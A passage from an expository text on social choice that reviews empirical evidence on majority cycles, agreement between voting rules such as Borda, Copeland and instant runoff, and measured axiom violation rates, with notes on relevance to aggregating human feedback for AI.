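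The distinction also affects what people can truthfully say about a decision. Somebody who follows the instruction "if there is a Condorcet winner, use the Copeland rule, and otherwise use Borda" is using one combined rule, Black's rule, on every profile. If a participant insists on Borda and the profile has no Condorcet winner, telling them that Borda was used would be misleading, because a profile with a Condorcet winner would have led to Copeland. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception. It doesn't matter to people who care only whether the outcome fits the profile, but it does to people who care which rule is in force. They often can't check, because outsiders may see the votes and the result but not the rule.

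Abramowitz and Mattei offer the framework as a better foundation than standard social choice for handling human feedback in AI, because people care about how a decision is made as well as what is decided. So far the framework consists of definitions and small proofs, and Abramowitz and Mattei do not judge which axioms are worth having.

An axiom's definition determines whether it has a natural violation rate. Pareto optimality, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency each concern one profile and its outcome, so researchers can check them for each decision and count the failures. Independence, strategy-proofness and anonymity compare a rule's outcomes on different profiles. To calculate a violation rate for these axioms, researchers must make a further choice, such as which alternative to remove or which voters may misreport. Different choices can produce different rates for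 the same rule on the same ballots.

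## Majority cycles and agreement between rules in real elections

How often the majority axioms apply to real elections depends on how common majority cycles are. If cycles are rare, all Condorcet-consistent rules will nearly always choose the same winner, and it matters more how often rules such as Borda choose a different one. Estimates of how common cycles are depend heavily on the source of the preference profiles, which theorists mostly generated at random for decades.

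### Cycles among random ballots

The usual random model is impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. With three voters and three alternatives, this gives 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each majority needs at least two of the three voters, so the three majorities need at least six supporting votes. A voter with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the majorities, so every voter must support exactly two. Only the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B do so, and each majority has two supporters only if each voter holds a different one of these rankings. The three rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways. The opposite cycle adds another six, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

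For a large electorate, the calculation uses majority margins. Score each voter +1 for preferring A to B and −1 for the reverse, and do the same for B over C and for C over A. The three totals are the margins, and with many voters they approximately follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero. Two of the six rankings (A > B > C and its reverse) give the first two scores the same sign and the other four give them opposite signs, so the correlation is 2/6 − 4/6 = −1/3. The same holds for the other pairs of margins. A cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign, and for normal variables with these correlations the probability is

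2 × [1/8 + (3/4π) · arcsin(−1/3)] ≈ 0.088.

About 8.8% of large random electorates have a majority cycle over three alternatives. If the three majorities were independent coin tosses, the figure would be 25%. Simulation studies consistently find that cycles become more frequent as the number of alternatives grows.

Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, who study the preferences people actually hold and what voting rules do with them, argue in *Behavioural social choice* that such figures come from a very unusual assumption, called impartial culture. Under this assumption, every pair of alternatives is exactly tied in the population from which the voters come. A sample with an odd number of voters cannot reproduce a tie, so chance alone decides every majority, however large the sample.

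A small departure from the tie sharply changes the prediction. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 voters all rank A > B > C and the other 95% vote at random. A's expected margin over B is then 500 votes, with a standard deviation of about 100, and the same is true of B over C and A over C. A cycle would require at least one of these margins to fall five standard deviations below its expected value, which has a probability of less than one in a million. Likewise, if the population has a cycle, a large sample will almost certainly reproduce it. Whether a large electorate produces a cycle therefore depends on the population's actual preferences, which cannot be inferred from axioms or random ballots.

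### Why shared structure removes cycles

Single-peakedness is the best-known structure that rules out cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that each voter likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. If an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Against any alternative to its right, it has the support of the middle voter and everyone to that voter's left, which is a majority. The same argument works for alternatives to its left.

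No large electorate is perfectly single-peaked, since almost every possible ranking is held by someone. But a much weaker condition is enough to prevent a cycle. Suppose again that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that nobody is indifferent. More than half the voters place C above A, and more than half place A above B, so more voters belong to both groups than to neither. Those in both rank C > A > B, while those in neither rank B > A > C. The same argument applies to the other two pairs of majorities. A cycle therefore requires each of the three rotating rankings (A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B) to be more common than its exact reverse.

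Let B be a centrist alternative between A on the left and C on the right. Whichever way a cycle runs, one of its three rankings places B last, and the reverse of that ranking places B first. A cycle is therefore impossible as long as each ranking with B last is less common than its reverse. Because this condition concerns proportions, it can hold even in an electorate that contains all six rankings, where the domain results of Dasgupta and Maskin do not apply.

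### Cycles in 253 national elections

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) is the broadest test of whether electorates have enough of this structure. It covers 253 elections (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential) in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Barbaro and Kurella were responding to Sen, who argued in 2017 that the debate on electoral reform needed a comprehensive empirical study of majority cycles, ideally across different periods and societies.

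Their data come from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which adds the same questions to national post-election surveys. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing any unrated party last. They then counted how many respondents preferred each member of every pair. The data include about 424,000 respondents, or roughly 1,700 per election.

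They found one cycle that left a presidential election without a Condorcet winner, in Peru in 2011, and none that did so in a parliamentary election. Under impartial culture, about 22 of the 253 elections would have cycles if each had only three alternatives, and more would with the larger numbers of parties in these surveys. If the 212 parliamentary elections were independent, a true cycle rate above about 1.4% would have had at least a 95% chance of producing such a cycle. Elections in the same country resemble each other, so this bound is rough.

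A survey can miss a cycle, or show one that doesn't exist, because of who happened to take part. Barbaro and Kurella used the bootstrap to check for this. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from the original respondents, allowing repeats, and looked for a cycle in each. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no sample had a cycle, and in eleven others fewer than 1% did. The share was higher in two, Peru's 2011 parliamentary election (about 18%) and Iceland's 2003 election (about 11%). In the Peruvian presidential election, 73.9% of the samples gave a consistent majority ranking even though the original sample did not.

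Barbaro and Kurella also checked how much their treatment of the data mattered.

- Where the surveys supplied weights to correct for under-represented groups of voters, Barbaro and Kurella applied them. Both Peruvian cycles vanished from all 10,000 samples, and Alejandro Toledo became the Condorcet winner of the presidential election in 96.7% of them. In Croatia's 2007 election, however, weighting produced cycles in 11.4% of the samples.
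- They added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, which breaks ties and imitates careless answers. Iceland's rate fell to 2%. Four elections, including Peru's, had cycles in more than 5% of the repetitions.
- They replaced missing ratings with the median rating of the same party. This sometimes changed the Condorcet winner but had no meaningful effect on the frequency of cycles.

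The Croatian result shows that weighting can create a cycle as well as remove one, which is a reason for caution about the Peruvian result. Even if Peru counts as a genuine case, the rate is one in 253.

A cycle can also occur among the losing parties. This would not affect Condorcet consistency, but pairwise majority consistency would not apply because there would be no majority ranking to preserve. Barbaro and Kurella checked every set of three parties or candidates, about 8,100 in all, and found cycles in five, or 0.06%.

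Barbaro and Kurella attribute this to approximate single-peakedness. Respondents rated parties lower the further they placed them from themselves on a left-right scale, and they put centrist parties last less often than the parties on either side. Barbaro and Kurella report that their statistical model accounts for 83% of the variation in ratings when it includes adjustments for individual respondents and elections. Ideological distance alone accounts for about 51%. They also find that one dimension is seldom enough to describe the ratings. Two dimensions were adequate in 34% of elections, and three were adequate in another 49%. In classic results on voting in several dimensions, a Condorcet winner almost never exists when any combination of policies is available. Cycles are evidently much less likely when voters choose among a handful of established parties.

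The Dutch election of 2017 was the closest contest among three parties, and it shows how the structure of voters' preferences can make a cycle unlikely even when margins are narrow. Democrats 66 (D66), a centrist party, beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GreenLeft by 376 to 368. One way to produce a cycle is to reverse both results while D66 still beats GreenLeft. The only strict ranking that helps reverse both is GreenLeft > VVD > D66, which puts the centrist party last and was held by only 50 of the 938 respondents. Sixteen extra respondents with this ranking would be enough to create the cycle, but a random draw of sixteen people would almost never consist only of them. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties.

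### Exceptions and earlier evidence

The political scientist Adrian van Deemen surveyed the earlier evidence in 2014 and was more cautious. According to Barbaro and Kurella, he concluded that the practical relevance of cycles was far from settled, largely because reliable data were lacking. Much of the evidence until then came from simulations, academic societies, referendums and local elections. The new study provides reliable data for national elections but offers little evidence about other kinds of collective decision.

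Barbaro and Kurella find two probable cycles in the earlier literature on national elections. Richard Potthoff and Michael Munger identified one in the 2016 US presidential election, and Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found another in Denmark's 1994 election. The 2025 data could not have confirmed the American cycle, because Barbaro and Kurella had to leave out recent US presidential elections, whose surveys collected ratings for only two candidates.

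An election without cycles may also lack a clear winner. Barbaro and Kurella cite a study by Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that most had no party that strictly beat every other, though all had at least one party that no other party beat. When an election has several of these weaker majority winners, different Condorcet-consistent rules may choose different parties.

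Ranked ballots avoid the step from ratings to rankings. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked large collections of them for a Condorcet winner.

| Source of ballots | Elections or polls | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, public offices and a professional association | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
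| Small internet polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The internet polls are the outlier, since only 74% had a Condorcet winner. They come from a free website where anyone can set up a vote, and those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Ties are common with so few voters, and Todd and Volić require a Condorcet winner to beat every other option outright. Some of the other 26% therefore lack a winner because of ties, and the share with cycles is lower than 26% by an unknown amount. Still, these polls suggest that the 99% figure may not hold for small groups that choose among many options.

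In both of the American elections without a Condorcet winner, the cycle included at least one narrow majority. In the 2022 race for an Oakland school board seat, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes and Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, but Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 of the voters who ranked Manigo above Hutchinson had ranked them the other way, there would have been no cycle. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, the smallest of the three majorities was 15 votes.

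### How often rules choose the same winner

Because cycles are so rare, Kemeny, Copeland and maximal lotteries elect the same winner in nearly all of these political elections. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) likewise reports a Condorcet winner in over 99% of its real and simulated elections and treats the choice of Condorcet method as mostly unimportant. These results leave open how often rules that are not Condorcet consistent elect a different winner.

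*The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (Regenwetter et al., 2007) was an early attempt to measure this. It compared the Condorcet, Borda and plurality results in four presidential elections of the American Psychological Association. These elections are unusually informative because around 20,000 members ranked five candidates in each, probably sincerely. The three methods agreed far more than two centuries of theory had led researchers to expect. Regenwetter and colleagues later extended the analysis to all eight elections from 1998 to 2005.

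Many members ranked only some of the candidates, and the result could depend on how their ballots were interpreted, so Regenwetter and colleagues used two interpretations. One places every unranked candidate below the ranked ones, and the other assumes no preference between an unranked candidate and any other. They drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of ballots for each election. In six of the eight elections, all three methods chose the same winner in more than 99% of the samples under both interpretations. When they generated random ballots over five candidates instead, the three methods agreed only 34% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. They found no sign of a cycle in any of the eight elections.

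The exceptions mostly involved plurality, which uses only first places. In 1999, all three methods agreed in 79% of the samples under the first reading and 84% under the second. In 2005, the figures were 2% and 63%, though Borda and Condorcet still agreed in 96% and 89% of the samples.

Eight elections in one association are limited evidence for a general claim. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods on 521 single-winner elections, mostly political. All five chose the same winner in 85.4% of them. Instant runoff chose the Condorcet winner 98.4% of the time, Borda 94.8% and plurality 91.3%. Borda's rate was lower, at 89.4%, among 69 elections in trade unions and similar organizations.

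These percentages probably overstate how often the rules would agree if every voter ranked all the candidates. On average, 41.8% of voters marked only one candidate, and if everyone did so, all the rules would agree. Calia and colleagues also note that their data include uncompetitive races, such as a 2020 presidential primary in Hawaii that Joe Biden won after his last serious rival had withdrawn. The rules were more likely to disagree in closer elections.

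The Borda figure matters most for AI, because the standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count. In Barbaro and Kurella's survey data, where respondents rated most of the parties instead of just one, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases. The ballots give a similar result, so Borda violates Condorcet consistency in roughly one election in fifteen or twenty. Borda chose the Condorcet winner 98% of the time when that winner was a social democratic or liberal party, but only 85% of the time when it was conservative or Christian democratic. A rule that rarely departs from the majority on average can therefore still do so more often at the expense of one side.

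Two real elections show how much disagreements between rules can vary. In the Psychological Association's 2007 election, James Bray was the Condorcet winner but would have lost under Borda. He beat his closest rival with 51% of the ballots that ranked either of them, and trailed by 39,424 Borda points to 39,518. With margins this small, it is hard to call either outcome a serious mistake. The majority margins were larger in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Bob Kiss won by instant runoff, and Kurt Wright had the most first places, but Andy Montroll beat Kiss by 4,067 votes to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Borda would have elected Montroll, even though it fails the majority axiom.

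In a three-candidate race, instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated in the first round, because a Condorcet winner who reaches the final round always wins it. This happened to Nick Begich in Alaska's 2022 special congressional election, but it seems to be uncommon. In their *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, researchers at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy examined about 4,000 real ranked elections and found that instant runoff and Condorcet methods agreed in the overwhelming majority.

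Plurality is less likely to pick the Condorcet winner when many parties compete. D66, the Condorcet winner of the 2017 Dutch election, received only 12% of the vote. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61% of parliamentary elections held under proportional representation. Voters in these elections may have voted tactically, so the results do not isolate the effect of the rule.

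Lachat and Laslier (2024), in *Alternatives to plurality rule for single-winner elections*, use voters' ratings of parties from the same cross-country surveys to simulate who would win under plurality, a two-round system, instant runoff, approval voting (in which voters may support any number of candidates) and rules that use numerical or verbal grades. They relate how often the rules disagree to features of each country, such as ideological polarization and the number of parties. Barbaro and Kurella report that Lachat and Laslier also found almost no majority cycles. Because the study examines how agreement between rules varies with the electorate, it is a better guide for AI developers than any single average rate of agreement.

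### Similar winners but different resistance to strategy

Voting rules can agree on honest ballots without being interchangeable. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) compares 54 rules on efficiency and resistance to strategy. Efficiency is the share of elections in which honest voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility. Resistance to strategy is the share in which no group of voters could elect someone they all prefer by changing their ballots.

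Their main data come from the Politbarometer, a regular German survey in which people rate politicians. From 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, they formed every possible contest among three politicians, which gave 126,637 artificial elections, and treated the ratings as utilities. The table gives the results for eight of the rules.

| Rule | Efficiency | Resistance to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77.5% |
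| Borda | 95.4% | 62.3% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Kemeny | 95.2% | 84.6% |
| Instant runoff | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise instant runoff | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Highest total rating | 100% | 18.1% |
| One voter's ballot at random | 51.8% | 100% |

Efficiency differs by less than one percentage point among the rules other than plurality and the last two. Choosing the highest total rating is perfectly efficient by construction, because the rule adds up the same numbers that define efficiency. Resistance to strategy, by contrast, ranges from 18% to 100%.

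A table of axioms would have predicted the second column badly. Only the random ballot is strategy-proof, so the table would give the other seven rules the same score, although instant runoff is open to strategy in 2% of these elections and Borda in 38%. The random ballot is also the worst rule on the other measure, electing the best candidate only about half the time. Borda is vulnerable because voters can bury a strong rival by ranking that rival last, below a candidate they like even less. It is uncertain how much this would matter in practice, because Green-Armytage and colleagues measure whether a group could gain if it knew how everyone else would vote, not whether it would find and coordinate the necessary ballots.

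The same analysis was repeated on American survey data and on four mathematical models. The two surveys gave very similar results, and so did a model that places voters and candidates at random in an eight-dimensional space. Impartial culture gave different results, and its scores for resistance to strategy had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those from the more realistic sources. A model with a single left-right dimension was also an outlier, because it implies that only two candidates can be anyone's last choice. Neither completely random preferences nor perfectly single-peaked ones are therefore a reliable substitute for real preferences when comparing rules.

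### Few options, selected candidates and party loyalties

Elections offer voters few alternatives. The American, Scottish and Australian elections averaged between five and seven candidates, and Green-Armytage and colleagues studied only three-candidate contests. A language model can produce far more than 100 different responses to one prompt, and the number of possible cycles grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Five alternatives contain 10 sets of three, while 100 contain 161,700. If 0.06% of those 161,700 sets formed cycles, as in Barbaro and Kurella's data, there would be about 100 cycles. The majorities would then not form a ranking, though there might still be a Condorcet winner.

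Before anyone votes in an election, parties have also chosen nominees, weak contenders have withdrawn, and politicians have adjusted their positions to attract a majority. Sen's cake example has no such selection, so any division can challenge any other and cycles appear immediately. In elections, parties often settle such distributive conflicts among themselves and offer voters a few fixed packages. The low rate of cycles in elections may therefore depend as much on how politics forms the options as on what people want.

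Parties also shape voters' preferences. Campaigns tell voters where each party stands and which rivals to distrust, which helps arrange their rankings along common lines. People comparing two answers to a medical or legal question have no such guide, and may weigh accuracy, tone and length differently. Election data cannot show whether these differences produce cycles in feedback on AI responses.

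## How often rules break the axioms they fail

In real elections, Borda fails to elect the Condorcet winner roughly one time in fifteen or twenty. This violation rate is for one rule, one axiom and one source of profiles. Researchers have calculated rates for many other rules and axioms, and they range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

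### A formula for the violation rate

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, define the axiom violation rate (AVR) in a general form. For a rule F, a set of profiles 𝒫 and a set of axioms 𝒜,

AVR(F) = (1 / (|𝒜| · |𝒫|)) · Σ v(A, P, F(P)), summed over all axioms A and profiles P,

where v is 1 if the outcome F(P) violates axiom A on profile P, and 0 if it does not. With a single axiom, this is the share of profiles on which the rule violates it. With several, it is the average of those shares, so every axiom has the same weight.

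For an axiom with a condition, the rate is a product of two shares:

violation rate = (share of profiles where the condition holds) × (share of those profiles on which the rule violates the axiom).

How often a rule violates unanimity can depend heavily on the number of voters. Pandit and Cutrone (2023) simulated 13 voting systems on random profiles in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*. With six alternatives under impartial culture, plurality violated unanimity on 63% of profiles with three voters but only 0.04% of profiles with ten.

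Plurality's violation rate falls with more voters mainly because unanimous agreement becomes rarer. Three random voters agree about a given pair one time in four, and ten voters one time in 512, which is 128 times less often. If everyone prefers A to B, then B has no first places, so plurality fails to put A higher only if A has none either. A voter who ranks A above B ranks A first a third of the time, so the chance that A has no first places is (2/3)³, or 30%, with three voters and (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, with ten. Over the 15 pairs, ten voters should produce a violation on about 15 × 1/512 × 1.7% = 0.05% of profiles, close to the simulated figure. In an election with thousands of voters, unanimity hardly ever occurs, so a measured violation rate of zero is no evidence about how a rule would treat it, but three annotators who compare the same two responses will agree quite often.

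The formula covers only axioms that one can check from a single profile and its outcome. For axioms that compare profiles, such as monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, the measured violation rate can range from a few percent to nearly 100%, depending on the choice of comparison.

### Thirteen axioms in committee elections

Caiata and colleagues studied rules that elect a committee of k winners, using 50 voters, five to seven alternatives and every possible k. For each combination, they drew 25,000 profiles from each of 16 synthetic sources and another 25,000 from an even mixture of the 16. The sources range from impartial culture to one in which all voters have the same ranking.

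Of the 13 axioms checked, seven concern alternatives that are popular or unpopular with voters in general. The Condorcet axiom, for example, says that if there is a committee whose every member beats every outsider by majority, the rule must elect it. The other six axioms protect groups of voters in proportion to their size. Under Dummett's condition, for example, if 50 voters elect five winners and 20 of the voters rank the same two alternatives on top, both must win.

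The table gives results for seven alternatives, averaged over sources and committee sizes. Borda elects the k alternatives with the most points. Under the single transferable vote (STV), the committee version of instant runoff, an alternative wins once its first-place votes exceed a quota, and votes above the quota pass to the voters' next choices. If no alternative exceeds the quota, the one with the fewest first-place votes drops out. Proportional approval voting chooses the committee with the highest total score. Each voter gives a committee 1 point for the first member they approve of, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on.

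| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet | Dummett's condition | Extended justified representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| STV | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Proportional approval voting | 4.3% | 30.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Neural network | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 32.6% | 12.5% |
| Committee with the fewest violations | 0.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

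Caiata and colleagues found the committees in the last row by checking every possible committee for each profile. The violation rate in that row is above zero because some profiles have no committee that satisfies all 13 axioms.

On average, Borda violates the axioms less than half as often as STV, even though STV provably satisfies Dummett's condition, a proportionality axiom, and Borda does not. The Condorcet axiom alone accounts for about 70% of STV's violations. Without it, the averages would be 1.3% for Borda and 1.6% for STV. On Dummett's condition and the two proportionality axioms most like it, Borda's average violation rate is 4.4% and STV's is almost exactly zero. STV is therefore still the better choice for someone who mainly wants to protect minorities.

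The last column covers extended justified representation, where a proof makes little practical difference. The axiom requires, roughly, that a large group of voters who approve several of the same alternatives include someone who approves of enough winners. Proportional approval voting always satisfies it. Borda can violate it, but its violation rate rounds to zero, while random committees violated it one time in eight. On these profiles, choosing proportional approval voting over Borda to guarantee this axiom would prevent almost no violations of it and would more than double the rate of Condorcet violations.

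With only one winner, the case closest to choosing a single response, Borda's average violation rate on the mixed source was 1.0%. Caiata and colleagues then searched for better point values than Borda's equal steps. After 1,000 rounds of small adjustments, their best set reduced the rate to 0.8%, so there may be little left to gain by adjusting the points.

### The effect of changing the source

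Violation rates were generally higher when voters' preferences were highly structured. The worst possible committees violated the axioms less often under impartial culture, where voters' preferences are random. Random voters produce more majority cycles, but they seldom agree in large numbers, and most of the 13 axioms require something only when many voters agree.

Small differences in how preferences are generated can also affect how often rules break axioms. Caiata and colleagues generated single-peaked preferences in two ways. When each voter's favourite was equally likely to be any alternative, many rules often violated local stability, which requires that no large enough group of voters all prefer the same losing alternative to every winner. When every single-peaked ranking was equally likely, these violations disappeared, probably because most single-peaked rankings start near the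 middle. With seven alternatives, 20 of the 64 possible rankings start with the central alternative and only two start at an end, so a committee has few voters at the extremes to leave out.

Caiata and colleagues also tested the rules on real profiles from PrefLib, an online library of preference data. They found 19 complete profiles with six alternatives, so the fair comparison is with their synthetic results for the same number of alternatives.

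| Rule | Synthetic profiles | Real profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| STV | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Neural network | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| Random committee | 22.6% | 19.2% |
| Committee with the fewest violations | 0.5% | 0.7% |

STV now does better than Borda, but there are so few profiles that the gap amounts to about five violations in total. Borda had a lower violation rate on the real profiles with five alternatives (1.5% against 1.9%), and STV had a slightly lower rate on those with seven (2.7% against 3.0%). This is too little evidence to conclude that either rule is generally better.

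The types of violation changed more than the averages between the synthetic and the real profiles. The rate of Condorcet violations fell from 11.3% to 4.4% for Borda and from 37.3% to 18.9% for STV, but Borda's rate for Dummett's condition rose from 2.7% to 8.9%. The synthetic profiles therefore gave too high an estimate of conflicts with the majority and too low an estimate of the harm to minorities.

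The most worrying results come from the neural network that Caiata and colleagues trained to predict which committee would violate the fewest axioms. It beat every existing rule on synthetic profiles, but on real ones it did worse than 11 of the 14, including one that simply copies the favourites of a randomly chosen voter. The comparison is a little unfair, because in the synthetic tests each version of the network was trained and tested on profiles from the same source, whereas the real profiles came from a new one. But a developer who tunes a rule to synthetic preferences would face the same problem.

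A proof does not depend on the source in this way, but it does depend on the details of the rule. With seven alternatives, STV violated Dummett's condition on 2.3% of the real decisions, which should be impossible in theory. Caiata and colleagues mention that they break ties differently from earlier work, so some edge cases do not match the theorems.

### Three-candidate elections modelled on real ballots

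Complete real ballots are too scarce to measure rare violations directly. *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2014) therefore fitted a model to the available ballots and used it to simulate more. In this spatial model, voters and candidates have positions in a space, and voters prefer closer candidates. Plassmann and Tideman's earlier work had found that the model's simulated elections closely matched three sets of real data. They simulated 16 million elections with between 10 and about a million voters, and checked 14 rules for ties and nine paradoxes.

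The table shows how often five of the rules failed to elect a Condorcet winner. Anti-plurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places, and the Coombs rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places until someone has a majority of first places.

| Rule | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,000,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-plurality | 23.9% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Plurality | 9.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
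| Borda | 6.2% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Instant runoff | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Coombs | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

All five rules fail Condorcet consistency, but in large electorates anti-plurality violates it about 50 times as often as Coombs does. Borda's violation rate of 2.6% is about half its rate in real elections, probably because many of those elections had more than three candidates.

Borda's violations follow a simple pattern. An alternative's Borda count is a constant plus half the sum of its majority margins. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and write m(A, B) for A's margin over B. Then B gets more points than A exactly when

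m(B, C) > 2·m(A, B) + m(A, C).

Borda therefore fails to elect a Condorcet winner only if that candidate's victories are narrow compared with the rival's victory over the third candidate. In the earlier five-person example, blue beat red and green by one vote each, and red beat green by five, so the inequality was 5 > 3.

The inequality also explains why adding one voter can change the violation rate almost eightfold when few people vote. Borda failed to elect a Condorcet winner in only 0.8% of elections with 10 voters, but in 6.2% with 11. The smallest majority among 11 voters is 6 to 5, a margin of one. If A beats both rivals by that margin, B can still get a higher Borda score by beating C 8 to 3. Among 10 voters the smallest margin is two, so B would have to beat C 9 to 1. Many of the closest contests also become ties, in which case there is no Condorcet winner to pass over.

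The rates for more extreme failures are lower. Borda can reject a candidate whom a majority of voters rank first, but Plassmann and Tideman estimate that this happens in at most one in 2,500 elections with 1,000 or more voters, and in about one in 50 elections with 11 voters. For anti-plurality, the estimates are about one in 34 and one in six, respectively. They consider anti-plurality's rate high enough to reject the rule and Borda's low enough to tolerate. But they cite the political scientist Dan Felsenthal, who would disqualify any rule that can make such a serious mistake, however improbable.

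For axioms that compare profiles, Plassmann and Tideman mostly looked at changes by a single voter, such as one person's decision to stay at home in the no-show paradox. In their simulations, paradoxes that depend on one voter became negligible as the electorate grew, because one voter matters only when the result is extremely close. Failures to elect the Condorcet winner did not become negligible. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams had already asked whether flaws like the no-show paradox are rare enough not to matter in practice, and *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions* (Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel, 2019) later studied this question for six Condorcet-consistent rules.

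### Rare paradoxes and common ones

The tournament equilibrium set, a voting rule with a complicated recursive definition, is an extreme example of a rule that fails axioms without practical consequences. For more than 20 years nobody knew whether it had several basic properties. A 2011 proof showed that it has none of them, but the counterexample had about 10¹³⁶ alternatives. Researchers later found smaller counterexamples, but these are still extremely rare.

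This case led Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016) to measure two other paradoxes in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, using exact counting, simulation and real data. One is the Condorcet loser paradox, which occurs when a rule elects an alternative that loses to every other one. Some Condorcet-consistent rules can do this, including maximin, which elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest.

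The exact counts use impartial anonymous culture, the assumption that every possible list of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely. Four alternatives can be ranked in 24 ways, so a profile is a point whose 24 whole-number coordinates count the voters who hold each ranking. A statement such as "A beats B" is a linear inequality in these coordinates, so the profiles with a paradox are the whole-number points inside a many-sided shape. A theory by the mathematician Eugène Ehrhart gives formulas for counting these points.

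In large electorates, about 8% of profiles have a Condorcet loser and no Condorcet winner, which is the only situation where a Condorcet-consistent rule could elect the loser. Maximin elects the loser in 0.06% of all profiles, or less than 1% of those where it could. Brandt and colleagues found that none of the Condorcet-consistent rules they studied elected the loser in 314 PrefLib profiles or in roughly 11 million four-film elections that other researchers had built from Netflix ratings. Plurality elected the loser in 12 of the 314 PrefLib profiles.

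The agenda contraction paradox, in which removing losing alternatives changes the result, is much more common. Maura-Rivero and colleagues produced this type of reversal by removing green. With four alternatives and 1,000 voters under impartial anonymous culture, the paradox affected Borda in about a third of profiles and Copeland in about 9%. In the PrefLib data, it affected Borda 17 times (5%), Copeland three times and maximin once.

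Part of Copeland's advantage in the simulations comes from declaring ties. If a rule elects a single alternative that loses to another by majority, removing all the other alternatives reverses the result. A rule can avoid this reversal by declaring a tie, as Copeland does when three alternatives form a cycle, but a low violation rate achieved this way is less impressive.

In the Netflix data, about 54,650 of the 11 million elections, or 0.5%, had no Condorcet winner. The paradox occurred in nearly all of these under Borda, about a third under maximin and 8% under Copeland. Across all elections, maximin's rate is below 0.2%. Borda's is at least 0.5% and could be higher, since the paradox can also occur under Borda when a Condorcet winner exists.

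### Why Arrow's conditions seem to fail almost everywhere

Pandit and Cutrone's simulation appears to contradict these modest rates. They measured how often 13 systems violate Arrow's conditions on 10,000 random profiles per setting. With at least four alternatives and 30 voters, every system except pairwise majority had a "joint violation" on more than 98% of profiles.

A joint violation means that the system broke at least one of unanimity, independence and transitivity. Unanimity violations are almost absent with ten or more voters, and only pairwise majority can produce an intransitive result. Almost all joint violations by the other 12 systems are therefore independence violations.

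To test independence on a profile, Pandit and Cutrone took each pair of alternatives, A and B, and generated 500 other random profiles in which the same voters preferred A to B but everything else could change. If the collective order of the pair differed in even one of the 500, including a change from a win to a tie, they counted the original profile as a violation.

This procedure can find violations on nearly every profile even if few rearrangements cause one. Suppose only one random rearrangement in a thousand changes the order of a given pair. Four alternatives have six pairs, so the test makes up to 3,000 comparisons, and the chance of at least one change in 3,000 is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. The test checks whether some rearrangement of the other preferences could change the order of some pair, not how often a plausible change would do so. For Borda with four alternatives under impartial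 anonymous culture, the test finds violations on 99.9% of profiles, whereas removing losing alternatives changes the result on about a third.

Measured violation rates depend on the test, even among simulations of Arrow's conditions. Pandit and Cutrone report violation rates for Copeland and Coombs about 20 percentage points higher than those in a 2020 study by Keith Dougherty and Jac Heckelman, which used a different algorithm on three alternatives. Pandit and Cutrone's algorithm can miss violations, so more comparisons could only raise their rates.

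Pairwise majority's joint violations are its failures to produce a consistent ranking. With 100 voters under impartial anonymous culture, these occur on 7% of profiles with three alternatives and 78% of those with six. Majority cycles are rare in real elections, so these figures reflect the random preferences more than the rule. Pandit and Cutrone warn that other distributions may give different results.

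### Violations that survive small changes

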